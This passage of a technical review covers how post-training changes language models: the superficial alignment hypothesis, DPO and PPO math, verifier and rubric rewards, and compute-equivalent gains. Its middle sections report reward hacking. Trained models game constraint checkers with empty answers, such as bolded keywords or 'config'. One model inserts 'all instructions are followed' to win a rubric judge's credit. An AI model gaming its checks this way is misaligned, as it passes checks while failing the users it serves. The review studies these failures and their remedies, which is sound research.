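Most of this evidence comes from judges comparing answers to open-ended requests, and judges may reward style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested this in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked problems from GSM8K's training set. On the GSM8K test, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time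 and the mathematics copy 0.24% of the time. On questions that take two steps of fact-finding, the judge did prefer the more accurate model. The mathematics result still seriously weakens any claim that rests on preference judgments alone.

Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the amount of training data and found that, across several models and tasks, performance *P* rose with the number of examples *D* roughly as a power law, *P* ∝ *D*^(1/*b*). If *b* were 5, each doubling of the data would raise the score by about 15%. The law must eventually fail because no score can exceed 100%, but it had not clearly failed by 7,500 examples, the size of the GSM8K training set. When they sorted the wrong answers by type, they found that 100 examples removed most of the formatting mistakes that training could remove, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as they added more examples.

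Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) attributes a similar objection to Lambert: if the ability were already there, a few examples should bring a model close to its best score, and on many tasks they don't. This is good evidence that a thousand examples aren't enough for every task, but weaker evidence that the model gained a new ability. As Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge, it may instead have learned to apply reasoning it could already do.

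Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge, using 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. They trained the model on the events and then asked questions that needed one further step, such as naming the father of the artist who had Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023. The base model's score rose from 12% to 37%. A copy that had first practised multi-step questions rose from 27% to 55%. The models could therefore use some knowledge from fine-tuning, which contradicts the strictest reading of the hypothesis. The researchers say that the practice also made the model better at absorbing new facts, but the two gains, 25 and 28 points, are almost the same. The practice helped much more when the event was in the prompt, where the base model scored 34% and the practised one 71%.

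Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much of post-training is superficial. They counted as superficial whatever a model could learn by changing only its output layer, the final matrix that turns the preceding layers' result into a score for each possible next token. They froze the rest of base Llama 2 and trained the output layer to imitate the chat version's token probabilities.

That was enough to bring toxic and unsafe answers down to the chat version's level. It also recovered 78% of the chat version's gain in truthfulness, averaged over two model sizes, and 58% of its gain on GSM8K. In one bakery problem, the altered base model set out its working as neatly as the chat version but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) similarly suggests that much of the difference between base and tuned models is superficial, but that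 the difference in reasoning may not be.

The safety result also gives cause for concern, because if a shallow adjustment can make a model refuse requests, a little further training may be able to remove those refusals.

### Which layers change

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measured where fine-tuning alters a model by comparing base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest, the internal signals of the two versions were nearly identical for the first 56 layers, scoring above 0.98 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. By the last layer the score had dropped to about 0.94. The weights also changed most near the end. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the last layer changed about twice as much as the early ones.

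The layers that change most are not necessarily the best ones to train. Zhao and colleagues divided the layers into five blocks and varied which blocks received LoRA weights, keeping the number of weights similar. On GSM8K, OLMo 2 7B reached 37.5% when they trained a single intermediate block, against 28% when they spread the weights over all the layers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the last block gave 13.5%, against 19% for all layers. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that changes at the very end of the model can't produce all of the gain in mathematics.

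A developer could reasonably try training the middle layers first, but it is too early to say that instruction following is located there. The best result for the 32-billion-parameter model was only 32%, lower than for the 7-billion one, so the training probably left much of the larger model's ability unused. When Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between base and fine-tuned models, scores moved by only 0.001 to 0.003 in the example they give. They also cite a 2025 study that used another method and found the final layers to be the critical ones for following instructions.

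### How short a program is enough

The two sides of this dispute were partly talking past each other, because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed a common measure. In their terms, a task *T* is a supply of inputs and a rule for scoring the outputs. The *task complexity* at a target score δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches that score. When the program can use a model with weights θ, this becomes

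C(*T*_δ | θ) = min { length(*P*) : score(*P* with θ) ≥ δ }

The length doesn't include the model's weights. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one if it can call a pre-trained model.

No method can compute the shortest program in general. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore built many programs and kept the shortest they found for each score, so their figures are upper limits. Each program is a Python script plus a file, and standard software libraries are free. What the file contains depends on the method:

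- For prompting, it holds the prompt in compressed form.
- For training on examples, it holds the compressed examples, and the script does the training.
- For LoRA, it holds the trained numbers at 16 bits each. The 65,536 numbers in the earlier example would take about a million bits.

The model itself compresses the text. It takes −log₂ *p* bits to encode a token that the model gives probability *p*, so a token with a probability of 0.25 takes 2 bits and a highly predictable one takes almost none.

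Some of the programs were very short. Without adaptation, the three base models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. The script for the prompting methods alone takes up 3,704 bits, so if this program used prompting, as most of the shortest ones did, the prompt added only about 80 bytes. That is too little to teach school mathematics, so the ability must have been in the weights already. This is the clearest evidence for the hypothesis. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score from 22.63 to 34.43.

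Higher scores required far more information. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 1.2 million bits, roughly the size of one photograph. That program was about 275 times as long as the first and raised the score by 6.2 percentage points. Even longer programs did not improve the score substantially.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested instruction following with conditions that software can check, such as writing only in lowercase. The models reached their best scores with programs a little over 10 million bits long, or about 1.25 megabytes, although in a separate comparison Olmo 3 7B needed 25 million bits. Programs of that size can hold substantial information, and the training answers came from a version of Olmo 3 32B that had already been through reinforcement learning, so this result is weaker evidence of what the base models could do beforehand.

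Vergara-Browne and colleagues use these curves to answer the objections. Whether an adaptation looks superficial depends on the score required. A very short program can achieve most of the top score, while the last few points may take an enormous amount of information, which would explain why Raghavendra and colleagues saw scores keep rising with more data. In reply to Chen and colleagues, Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested training only the output layer and found that it gave neither short programs nor high scores. That layer is large, even though it is at the end of the model, and they see no reason to limit the word "superficial" to what it can learn.

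This explains how both sets of results can be true, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for an adaptation to count as superficial. They also measure only the size of the finished program, though a short program can take a lot of work to find. A LoRA file trained on 395,000 mathematics examples is counted only by its own size, so developers can't use these figures to estimate how much training they will need.

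The measure also gives a way to describe what full post-training does. Base SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached its best GSM8K score, 58.4%, only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the whole model. After post-training, the best score was 82.8%, and making the program longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. The length needed fell similarly for Olmo 3 7B. Part of this effect may arise because both models' post-training data included training material for these same tests.

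Post-training thus greatly reduced what a user has to supply to get a good answer, as the hypothesis predicts. But it also raised SmolLM3's best score 24 points above what Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get from the base model with a program of any length. They may have missed a better program, or post-training may have added an ability the base model lacked. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning in particular creates new abilities. SmolLM3's post-training was also large, using 37.5 billion tokens, 50,000 times as many as LIMA.

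## Training on preferences and on checks a program can make

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs someone to supply a good answer to every training request. In preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes the answers itself, and the scores come from people's choices or from a program. Both methods can make a model follow instructions much better than SFT alone. But training optimizes only the score, so a model can learn to score well without doing what the user wanted. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and it has been a serious problem in training models to follow instructions.

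### From comparisons to a reward

Choosing the better of two answers is often easier than writing a good one. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked each labeler to rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

To build the reward model that learns from these choices, developers usually take the SFT model and replace its last layer, so that it outputs a single score for an answer instead of next-token probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons, relates the scores to people's choices. If two answers have rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

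P = e^*r*₁ / (e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂)

With rewards of 2 and 1, the formula predicts that a person will choose the first answer 73% of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same result, because only the difference matters. The training loss is −log of the probability the formula gave to the person's choice. If the person chose the first answer, the loss is 0.31. If they chose the second, the loss is 1.31, and the update pushes the two rewards closer together.

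InstructGPT's reward models predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have. Labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. The reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of the labelers they had learned from, and 69.6% accurate for labelers whose data was not used in training.

### Staying near the reference model

A reward model is most reliable on answers like the ones people compared. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the SFT model, called the *reference model*, and penalise the model in training for moving away from it. The aim is to maximise

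E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and E is the average over prompts *x* and the answers *y* that the model writes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two models are. It is the average of log(π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*)) over the same answers, and it is zero when the models are identical. β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the reference model.

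This objective has an exact solution:

π(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) · e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / Z(*x*)

Z(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a request has only two possible answers. The reference model gives the good one a probability of 0.1 and the bad one 0.9, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β at 0.25, the good answer's weight becomes 0.1 × e⁴, or about 5.46, while the bad one's stays at 0.9. The good answer's new probability is 5.46/6.36, or about 0.86. With β at 1 it would be 0.23, and with β at 0.1 it would be almost 1.

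The formula multiplies the reference probabilities, so an answer the reference model would never give stays at zero. In that sense, preference tuning only selects among answers the model could already produce. But the multiplier can be enormous, so an answer that used to appear once in a million attempts can become the usual one. The formula doesn't determine whether that counts as a new ability.

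In practice nobody can compute Z(*x*), because it is a sum over every possible answer. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to approach the solution step by step. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the program subtracts the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The update then makes that answer more likely if the resulting score is higher than a separate network predicted, and less likely if it is lower.

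### Direct preference optimization

PPO is expensive and often unstable, since it involves several models at once and the main one has to keep writing new answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They rearranged the solution above to give the reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*)) + β log Z(*x*)

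Z(*x*) is the same for both answers to a request, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. In the example, the good answer went from 0.1 to 0.86 and the bad one from 0.9 to 0.14. Multiplying the log of each ratio by β gives about 0.54 and −0.46. These differ by 1, as the original rewards do. We can therefore recover the rewards from a tuned model's probabilities, up to a constant.

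Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model itself on the pairs. If people preferred answer *y*_w to answer *y*_l, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log(π(*y*_w|*x*) / π_ref(*y*_w|*x*)) − β log(π(*y*_l|*x*) / π_ref(*y*_l|*x*)) )

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. Tülu 3 uses DPO for its preference stage.

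### What preference tuning achieved in InstructGPT

InstructGPT was the first prominent demonstration that this kind of training could matter more than size. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors and took most of the prompts from customers who had been trying earlier versions of the models. On prompts from other customers, labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to GPT-3 with examples 71% of the time.

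Ouyang and colleagues checked two of the obvious worries about this result. Labelers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the labelers whose tastes it might have learned. The researchers also tried prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, in case the original prompts suited InstructGPT, and got similar results.

The comparison measures only which answers people preferred. On a test of truthfulness, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, although the larger versions did better. The training also made the models worse at some other tasks, though OpenAI limited this by mixing in pre-training text.

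The choice of prompts seems to have mattered too. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections, and labelers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. Those collections contain many classification and question-answering tasks, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

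### Optimizing the reward too far

A reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and enough training against it will eventually make the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying for endless human ratings. They let a 6-billion-parameter reward model play the part of the people and called its scores the gold reward. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained smaller reward models. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and watched the gold reward. It rose at first and later fell, while the small model's own score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

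R(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

where *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. The first term is the gain from moving towards better answers, and the second is the growing loss from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

In these experiments, adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, because the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

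How far a model can safely move depends on how much preference data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out the relationship. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

A developer who keeps *K* well below log *M* leaves improvement unused, but going well above it only exploits errors. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the law's dependence on *M* fitted the results very closely. This is rather discouraging for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by buying more data, because ten times as many comparisons raise log *M* by only 2.3. Ignoring constants, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would increase the possible gain by about 12%.

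DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits DPO-style methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward.

### Letting a program check the answer

Some conditions in a request, such as "use at most 20 sentences" or "mention the word 'harbour' three times", need no reward model because a few lines of code can check them. Such a condition is called a *constraint*, and the program that checks it a *verifier*. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used verifiers to train models on constraints in general. They took requests from Tülu 3's SFT data and added up to six constraints to each, avoiding combinations that contradict one another. The constraints came from 29 new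 templates and the 25 in IFEval, a widely used test. The reward for an answer is essentially the number of constraints it meets.

The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from DeepSeek. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this case, and the verifiers score them all. The *advantage* of answer *i* is how far its reward is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations:

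A_i = (*r*_i − mean) / (standard deviation)

Updates make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose there is one constraint, and 4 of the 16 answers meet it. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If only one answer passes, its advantage is 3.87, so the update strongly reinforces a rare success on a hard prompt.

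If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that such groups are common and that some versions of the algorithm filter them out. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) instead samples the answers in each group at different levels of randomness, and also changes how the advantage is calculated. Together, these changes improved scores on prompts with several constraints, but they were tested only on models with 2 and 3 billion parameters.

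Pyatkin and colleagues applied their method to the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after its DPO stage. The model's IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2. Its score on IFBench, whose constraints were not in the training data, rose from 25.5 to 44.6. It satisfied 7% of IFBench's constraints on word use before this training and 48% afterwards. Its scores on school mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one or two points.

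More varied training helped the models follow new constraints. Training on prompts with five or six constraints worked better than training on fewer, even though the tests use at most three. Training with a wider range of numbers in the constraints than the test uses worked at least as well as training with the test's range. Training with a range that did not overlap the test's range worked less well.

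The same verifiers can be used to build DPO training pairs, each with one answer that meets every constraint and one that does not. Pyatkin and colleagues compared GRPO with further DPO on such pairs, using the same prompts and starting from the DPO version of Tülu 3. GRPO reached 89.7 on IFEval and DPO reached 79.7, but their IFBench scores were much closer, at 30.6 and 29.3. One difficulty for DPO was that the five models supplying the answers met every constraint only 6% to 26% of the time, mostly on the same easy prompts. With GRPO, the model can learn from a hard prompt as soon as one of its own answers passes.

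This kind of training is also quick compared with other reinforcement learning. In a Microsoft AI chart that Lambert showed in the Cornell talk, the median attempt took 2 minutes for an instruction-following problem and 93 minutes for a software engineering problem.

### Passing the check without answering

The verifier checks only the constraints. In one of Pyatkin and colleagues' training prompts, the task was to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. The response also had to include at least 972 words, several highlighted sections, and the words "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview". In a clear case of reward hacking, the trained model repeated those five words in bold and never mentioned flowers. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares answers to ordinary requests, also fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

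Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same failure in DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading model. They asked it for an explanation, and three other models rated its answer 9.33 out of 10 on average. When they also required the response to contain exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". This response passed the verifier, but the rating fell to 2.00. Among the leading models they tested, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers.

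That pattern may have causes other than training on verifiers, since the models differ in many other ways. The Olmo 3 models give a better comparison, because their developers released versions from before and after RLVR. In all three pairs, the later version met more constraints but answered the requests less well. Because Olmo 3's RLVR also covered other tasks, Yoon and colleagues ran a controlled experiment too. They used Pyatkin and colleagues' method, and about 95,000 prompts from that work, to train models in five settings: Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without written-out reasoning, and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. On IFBench, the average constraint score rose from 26.98 to 44.93, while answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

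Some loss of quality is unavoidable when a constraint is awkward, such as never repeating a word in a tiramisu recipe. However, quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model had met the constraints before training. In one case, a user wanted an explanation of some code, with no word repeated more than five times. The model gave a sensible explanation that met the constraint before training, but afterwards its whole answer was "config".

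Yoon and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. Let *x* be the request, *c* the constraints and *y* the response. The probability that a response is the right one for both is

p(*y*|*x*, *c*) = p(*c*|*y*, *x*) · p(*y*|*x*) / p(*c*|*x*)

The denominator is the same for every response, so a good response needs both factors in the numerator to be high. The first is whether the response meets the constraints, which the verifier measures. The second is how likely the response is as a reply to the request alone, which the verifier's reward leaves out. For example, "No. 0 1 2 3 4" meets the constraints perfectly but is a very unlikely reply to the request alone.

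### Rewarding the answer as well

One remedy is to add a reward model that judges the whole answer. When a response met some constraints, Pyatkin and colleagues added a point if a reward model also scored it well and subtracted half a point if not. This brought the AlpacaEval 2 score back up to 31.6, but IFEval fell to 86.1 and IFBench to 30, so the model kept only about a quarter of its original gain on new constraints.

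Yoon and colleagues tried to put the missing factor back without another model. Their method, CALIF, uses the reference model to compute ℓ, the average log-probability per token of a response given the request without its constraints. Simply rewarding a high ℓ also failed, because the model learned to write long, repetitive text, in which the repeated phrases are very predictable.

CALIF therefore rewards only a range of values. Before training, the reference model answers each request twice, once with the constraints and once without. The ℓ of the first answer is the lower limit and that of the second is the upper limit. During training, a response then gets

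- the ordinary verifier reward if its ℓ is below the lower limit,
- the verifier reward plus 0.1 if its ℓ is within the range and it meets at least one constraint,
- nothing if its ℓ is above the upper limit.

The table shows results on IFBench for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B without reasoning.

| Training reward | Constraint score | Answer quality (out of 10) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
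| No further training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Verifier plus a bonus for high ℓ | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

Across all five settings, CALIF raised the average constraint score to 34.64 and left quality at 4.59, slightly above where it started. Models trained with CALIF also beat their untrained versions in 40 of 45 comparisons on three broader tests of instruction following. Models trained with the verifier alone did so in 14, so in most of these comparisons verifier-only training did not improve general instruction following.

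A stronger KL penalty is not a substitute, because it discourages every kind of change, including the ones the developer wants. When Yoon and colleagues raised β from 0.001 to 0.05 in verifier-only training, the smallest model's quality returned to 3.98, but its constraint score was only 23.00, less than a point above its starting value.

CALIF takes little compute to run, but its average gain in constraint score was less than half that of verifier-only training. Some of verifier-only training's extra gain must come from empty answers that nobody should want, but the experiments don't show how much. The models were also small, and an average quality of 4.59 leaves plenty of room for improvement.

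### Rubrics

A simple program can't check many of the conditions users care about, such as a friendly tone or advice suited to a beginner. A *rubric* breaks a request into yes-or-no questions, and a language model acting as judge answers each one. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VerIF*, used code to check the conditions it could and a large reasoning model to check the rest. They trained on about 22,000 examples and reported better instruction following, including on new constraints, with no loss of general ability.

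*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a training procedure built around rubrics at Meta. Experts wrote thousands of rubrics, from which one model learned to write more. A second model learned from experts' verdicts how to judge answers, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers then trained Llama 4 Maverick, giving it a reward of 1 if an answer met every criterion in its rubric and 0 otherwise. Its score rose from 51.4 to 58.1 on their own test, which counts an answer as correct only if it meets all its criteria, and from 37.4 to 40.3 on another test of long conversations.

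Rewarding the fraction of criteria met gave only 53.6. The test is all-or-nothing, so this comparison favors the all-or-nothing reward. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives other evidence against adding up points. It describes training on medical consultations in which a model could make up for missing the most important step by adding unrequested advice. In one response, the instruction to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters. Grouping the same criteria so that related ones had to be met together recovered a third of the lost quality.

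Rubrics also bring back the weaknesses of a learned reward, because a judge can be fooled in ways that a word counter can't. Early in training, He and colleagues' model began adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge gave it credit. The problem went away after He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric, one for whether the response was free of such self-praise and one for whether it was complete.

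Fixing one trick is easier than fixing a judge that makes many small mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they asked three leading models to check the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. With the weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made much the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted half of a two-part requirement, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or passed an answer that was merely on the right topic.

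A developer can watch for this by having a stronger model from another company grade some of the answers during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends tracking whether the gap between that model's scores and the training judge's scores grows, since a judge that is always too generous by the same amount would keep the gap constant.

Even a perfect judge would only enforce what the rubric contains. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the stronger judge, leading models preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's when they compared the same answers without it. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics mostly rewarded, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A training rubric therefore needs criteria for what an answer should leave out as well as what it should contain.

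## Measuring how much capability the tuning added

A tuned model usually scores higher than it did before tuning, but the scores alone don't show how big the improvement is. Ten extra points on a mathematics test may represent a very different amount of progress from ten on a knowledge quiz. Researchers can compare the two by estimating how much more pre-training compute would have given the same improvement. Some early post-training matched the effect of increasing compute more than a hundredfold, though only on certain tasks. It is harder to find out whether tuning gave a model new abilities or only made it use the ones it had.

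### Compute-equivalent gain

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Models trained with more compute are, fairly predictably, better at most things. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore used compute as a common currency. The *compute-equivalent gain* of a technique is how many times more training compute would give the same improvement. Calculating it takes four steps:

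1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the technique.
2. Measure the score *q* of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model without the technique would need to score *q*.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

Ideally, every model in the comparison has the balance between size and amount of training text that makes the best use of its compute.

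Davidson and colleagues used results from other papers rather than running their own experiments. They could rarely complete the third step exactly, because nobody had trained a model of the right size, but they could often give a lower limit. If a small model with the technique beats a larger one without it, the gain is at least the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. Training Toolformer took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP and training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³, so the gain on those questions was more than 20-fold.

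In other cases they assumed that multiplying compute by a fixed factor always adds the same number of points. On one mathematics test, multiplying compute by 200 raised the score from 52% to 72%. A technique that adds 8 points therefore has the same effect as multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

Most of the techniques surveyed had a gain above 5 on some benchmark, and several were above 20. Some of these involved only a better prompt. Where fine-tuning was necessary, it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

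### What InstructGPT cost and gained

InstructGPT has the largest gain in the survey and used one of the smaller amounts of compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute by counting tokens. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) went through about 13,000 examples 16 times. At 2,048 tokens each, the most GPT-3 could take in, that makes 426 million tokens, or 0.14% of the 300 billion in GPT-3's pre-training. Reinforcement learning used 256,000 attempts, which at the same length is 524 million tokens, or 0.17%. Training the reward model took almost no compute by comparison, so the total is about 0.31% of pre-training.

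This rough figure overstates the length of most requests and answers, which must have been shorter than 2,048 tokens. It also counts a token of reinforcement learning as taking no more compute than a token of pre-training, which is an underestimate because PPO runs several models at once. OpenAI's own "less than 2%" is a safer upper limit. Google's Flan tuning also took little compute. Chung and colleagues used about 0.2% of the pre-training compute to tune the 540-billion-parameter PaLM.

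The gain is estimated from labelers' preferences. Every size of GPT-3 had been trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so compute was proportional to the number of parameters, and the 175-billion-parameter model took about 130 times as much as the 1.3-billion one. Davidson and colleagues judged that SFT improved a well-prompted GPT-3 more than a 30-fold increase in size would have, and that reinforcement learning then improved the SFT model more than a 130-fold increase would have. They multiplied the two to get a gain in instruction following equivalent to over 3,900 times the compute.

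The evidence for 3,900 is much weaker than for 130. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a prompted GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, which directly supports a gain above 130. A gain of 3,900 would mean that the small InstructGPT matches a prompted GPT-3 with more than 5 trillion parameters, which OpenAI never trained. Davidson and colleagues suspect that techniques used together gain less than the product of their separate gains. One of their footnotes also multiplies 4 by 130 to get 520, where the main text has 3,900. They also point out that InstructGPT was trained to optimize labelers' preferences, so this measure is biased in its favor.

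The small InstructGPT also beat the largest GPT-3 on three other tests, again giving a gain above 130. Two tested summarization of news articles and Reddit posts. The third was TruthfulQA, where the gain is misleading. Tuning left the small model slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size. The small model presumably beat the largest GPT-3 only because GPT-3 had become less truthful as it grew, perhaps by learning more of the misconceptions in the test. A high compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that extra compute doesn't help with the task, rather than that the technique is good.

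On many other benchmarks, InstructGPT showed little or no gain.

### Why a gain on one test is not a general gain

Extra pre-training tends to improve a model at nearly everything, while most of the techniques in the survey help with a narrow set of tasks, so the same technique can look very valuable or worthless depending on the test.

| Technique | A test with a large gain | A test with a smaller gain |
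|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training | Labelers' preferences: above 130, perhaps above 3,900 | Many language benchmarks: none |
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Facts, arithmetic and dates: above 20 | Translation: none |
| Looking up similar text while predicting | Wikipedia articles: 43 | Last words of passages (LAMBADA): almost none |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science papers (Minerva) | Competition mathematics: above 67 | School word problems: about 5 |

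Toolformer was less useful overall than a model with 20 times its compute would have been. It did not improve at translation, even though it had a translation tool.

Several other things push the published figures upwards. Researchers choose which benchmarks to report, and they are more likely to include a comparison with a larger model if it favours their technique. Some of the larger models were undertrained for their size, so they were easy to beat. Davidson and colleagues first estimated a gain of about 9 for prompting PaLM to reason step by step, but got much lower figures when they repeated the calculation with newer models.

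Fitting a curve can produce badly wrong estimates too. When Minerva also generated many solutions and submitted the most common answer, the fitted gain on competition mathematics was 1,200,000. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high. They gave no figure for many agents, which are programs that let a model browse, run code and store notes, because a language model without such a program can't do the tasks, however large it is.

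The survey suggests that cheap tuning could often improve performance on a particular task as much as 10 or 100 times more pre-training would. It is poor evidence for any exact number, and the models it covers date from 2023 or earlier.

### Newer measurements

Compute-equivalent gains for the leading models of 2026 are not public, but AI companies have recently released data that bear on how much capability post-training added. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In December Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the same data for Claude in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and pointed out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. If two models have the same pre-training loss but one is much more capable, most of the difference probably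 comes from post-training.

Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability tests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The gain was larger at OpenAI, where GPT-4o scored 127 and the reasoning model o3 scored 149 with about the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), which gives those scores, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. That is plausible because, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model as GPT-4o.

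Over the same period, better pre-training was associated with a smaller gain than reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, which is 10 points above GPT-4o, while o3, which used reinforcement learning on the older base, scored 22 points above GPT-4o. Epoch AI, a research group, similarly notes that GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

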